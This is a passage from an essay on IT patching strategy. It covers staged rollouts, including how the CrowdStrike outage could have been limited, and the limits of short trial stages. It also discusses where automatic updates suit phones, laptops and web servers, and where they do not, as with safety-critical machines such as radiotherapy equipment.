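Vendors could run the same three stages two hours apart and finish in four hours instead of two days. That would have been enough time to catch CrowdStrike's fault, which crashed machines almost immediately. With a first stage of 1%, the fault would have hit about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

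Short stages miss faults that take longer to appear. Microsoft's defect showed only when servers were scarce and traffic was heavy, so a trial on a quiet night would have missed it. A fault in a monthly payroll run could stay hidden for weeks. Staging also fails to contain the damage when a broken machine can disrupt others. The FAA seems to have installed a single router, a smaller first stage than any in the example, but the trouble still spread across the country because the old systems were on the same network as the router.

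Small owners learn less from their own trials. If a patch has a fault that affects 5% of machines, perhaps because they use an unusual printer driver, a company that tries it on ten of its 1,000 computers has only a 40% chance of including an affected one. A vendor that tries it on 10,000 customers' machines will almost certainly include hundreds. Vendors should therefore do most of the staging and publish the results quickly, so that a hospital with two technicians doesn't have to repeat the tests.

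### Where automatic updates suit

Automatic updating suits phones, browsers and most office laptops because they are numerous, similar and easy to replace or restore. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) argues that most high-risk flaws are on users' non-critical computers, so automation could handle most of the work and leave people free for the difficult machines. Qualys sells patching tools, but the argument is sound if the owner knows which computers are critical, since even a laptop in a hospital corridor may be the one that displays drug doses.

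A machine's ability to recover from a bad update matters as much as the chance of getting one. Many Android phones keep two copies of the system and install the update on the one not in use. If the new copy fails to start, the phone automatically goes back to the old one. Since the CrowdStrike failure, Microsoft has added a feature to Windows 11 that lets a machine that can't start connect to the internet and download a repair. Owners of machines that can recover this way can accept faster updates, because a bad one takes minutes to fix and doesn't require a visit from a technician.

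Public web servers need patching fastest, because anyone on the internet can reach them. A large site can update automatically if it has several servers doing the same job. It takes one out of service, patches it, checks that it works and moves on to the next, so visitors notice nothing. Small sites that run on a single server can't do this, but for most of them an hour with a broken page does less harm than a break-in.

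Automatic updates are a poor choice for a pump controller, a radiotherapy machine or anything else that could hurt someone if it restarted at the wrong time. Engineers should choose when to install patches on these machines, and test them first on a duplicate if they have one. Until a patch is installed, they have to protect the machine with a network barrier or something similar.

Owners of services that have to stay up can also avoid updating the main system and its backup together, because a faulty update would make two identical machines fail at the same time. Updating the backup a day later leaves it exposed for an extra day, but the owner can reduce that exposure by keeping it off the internet.
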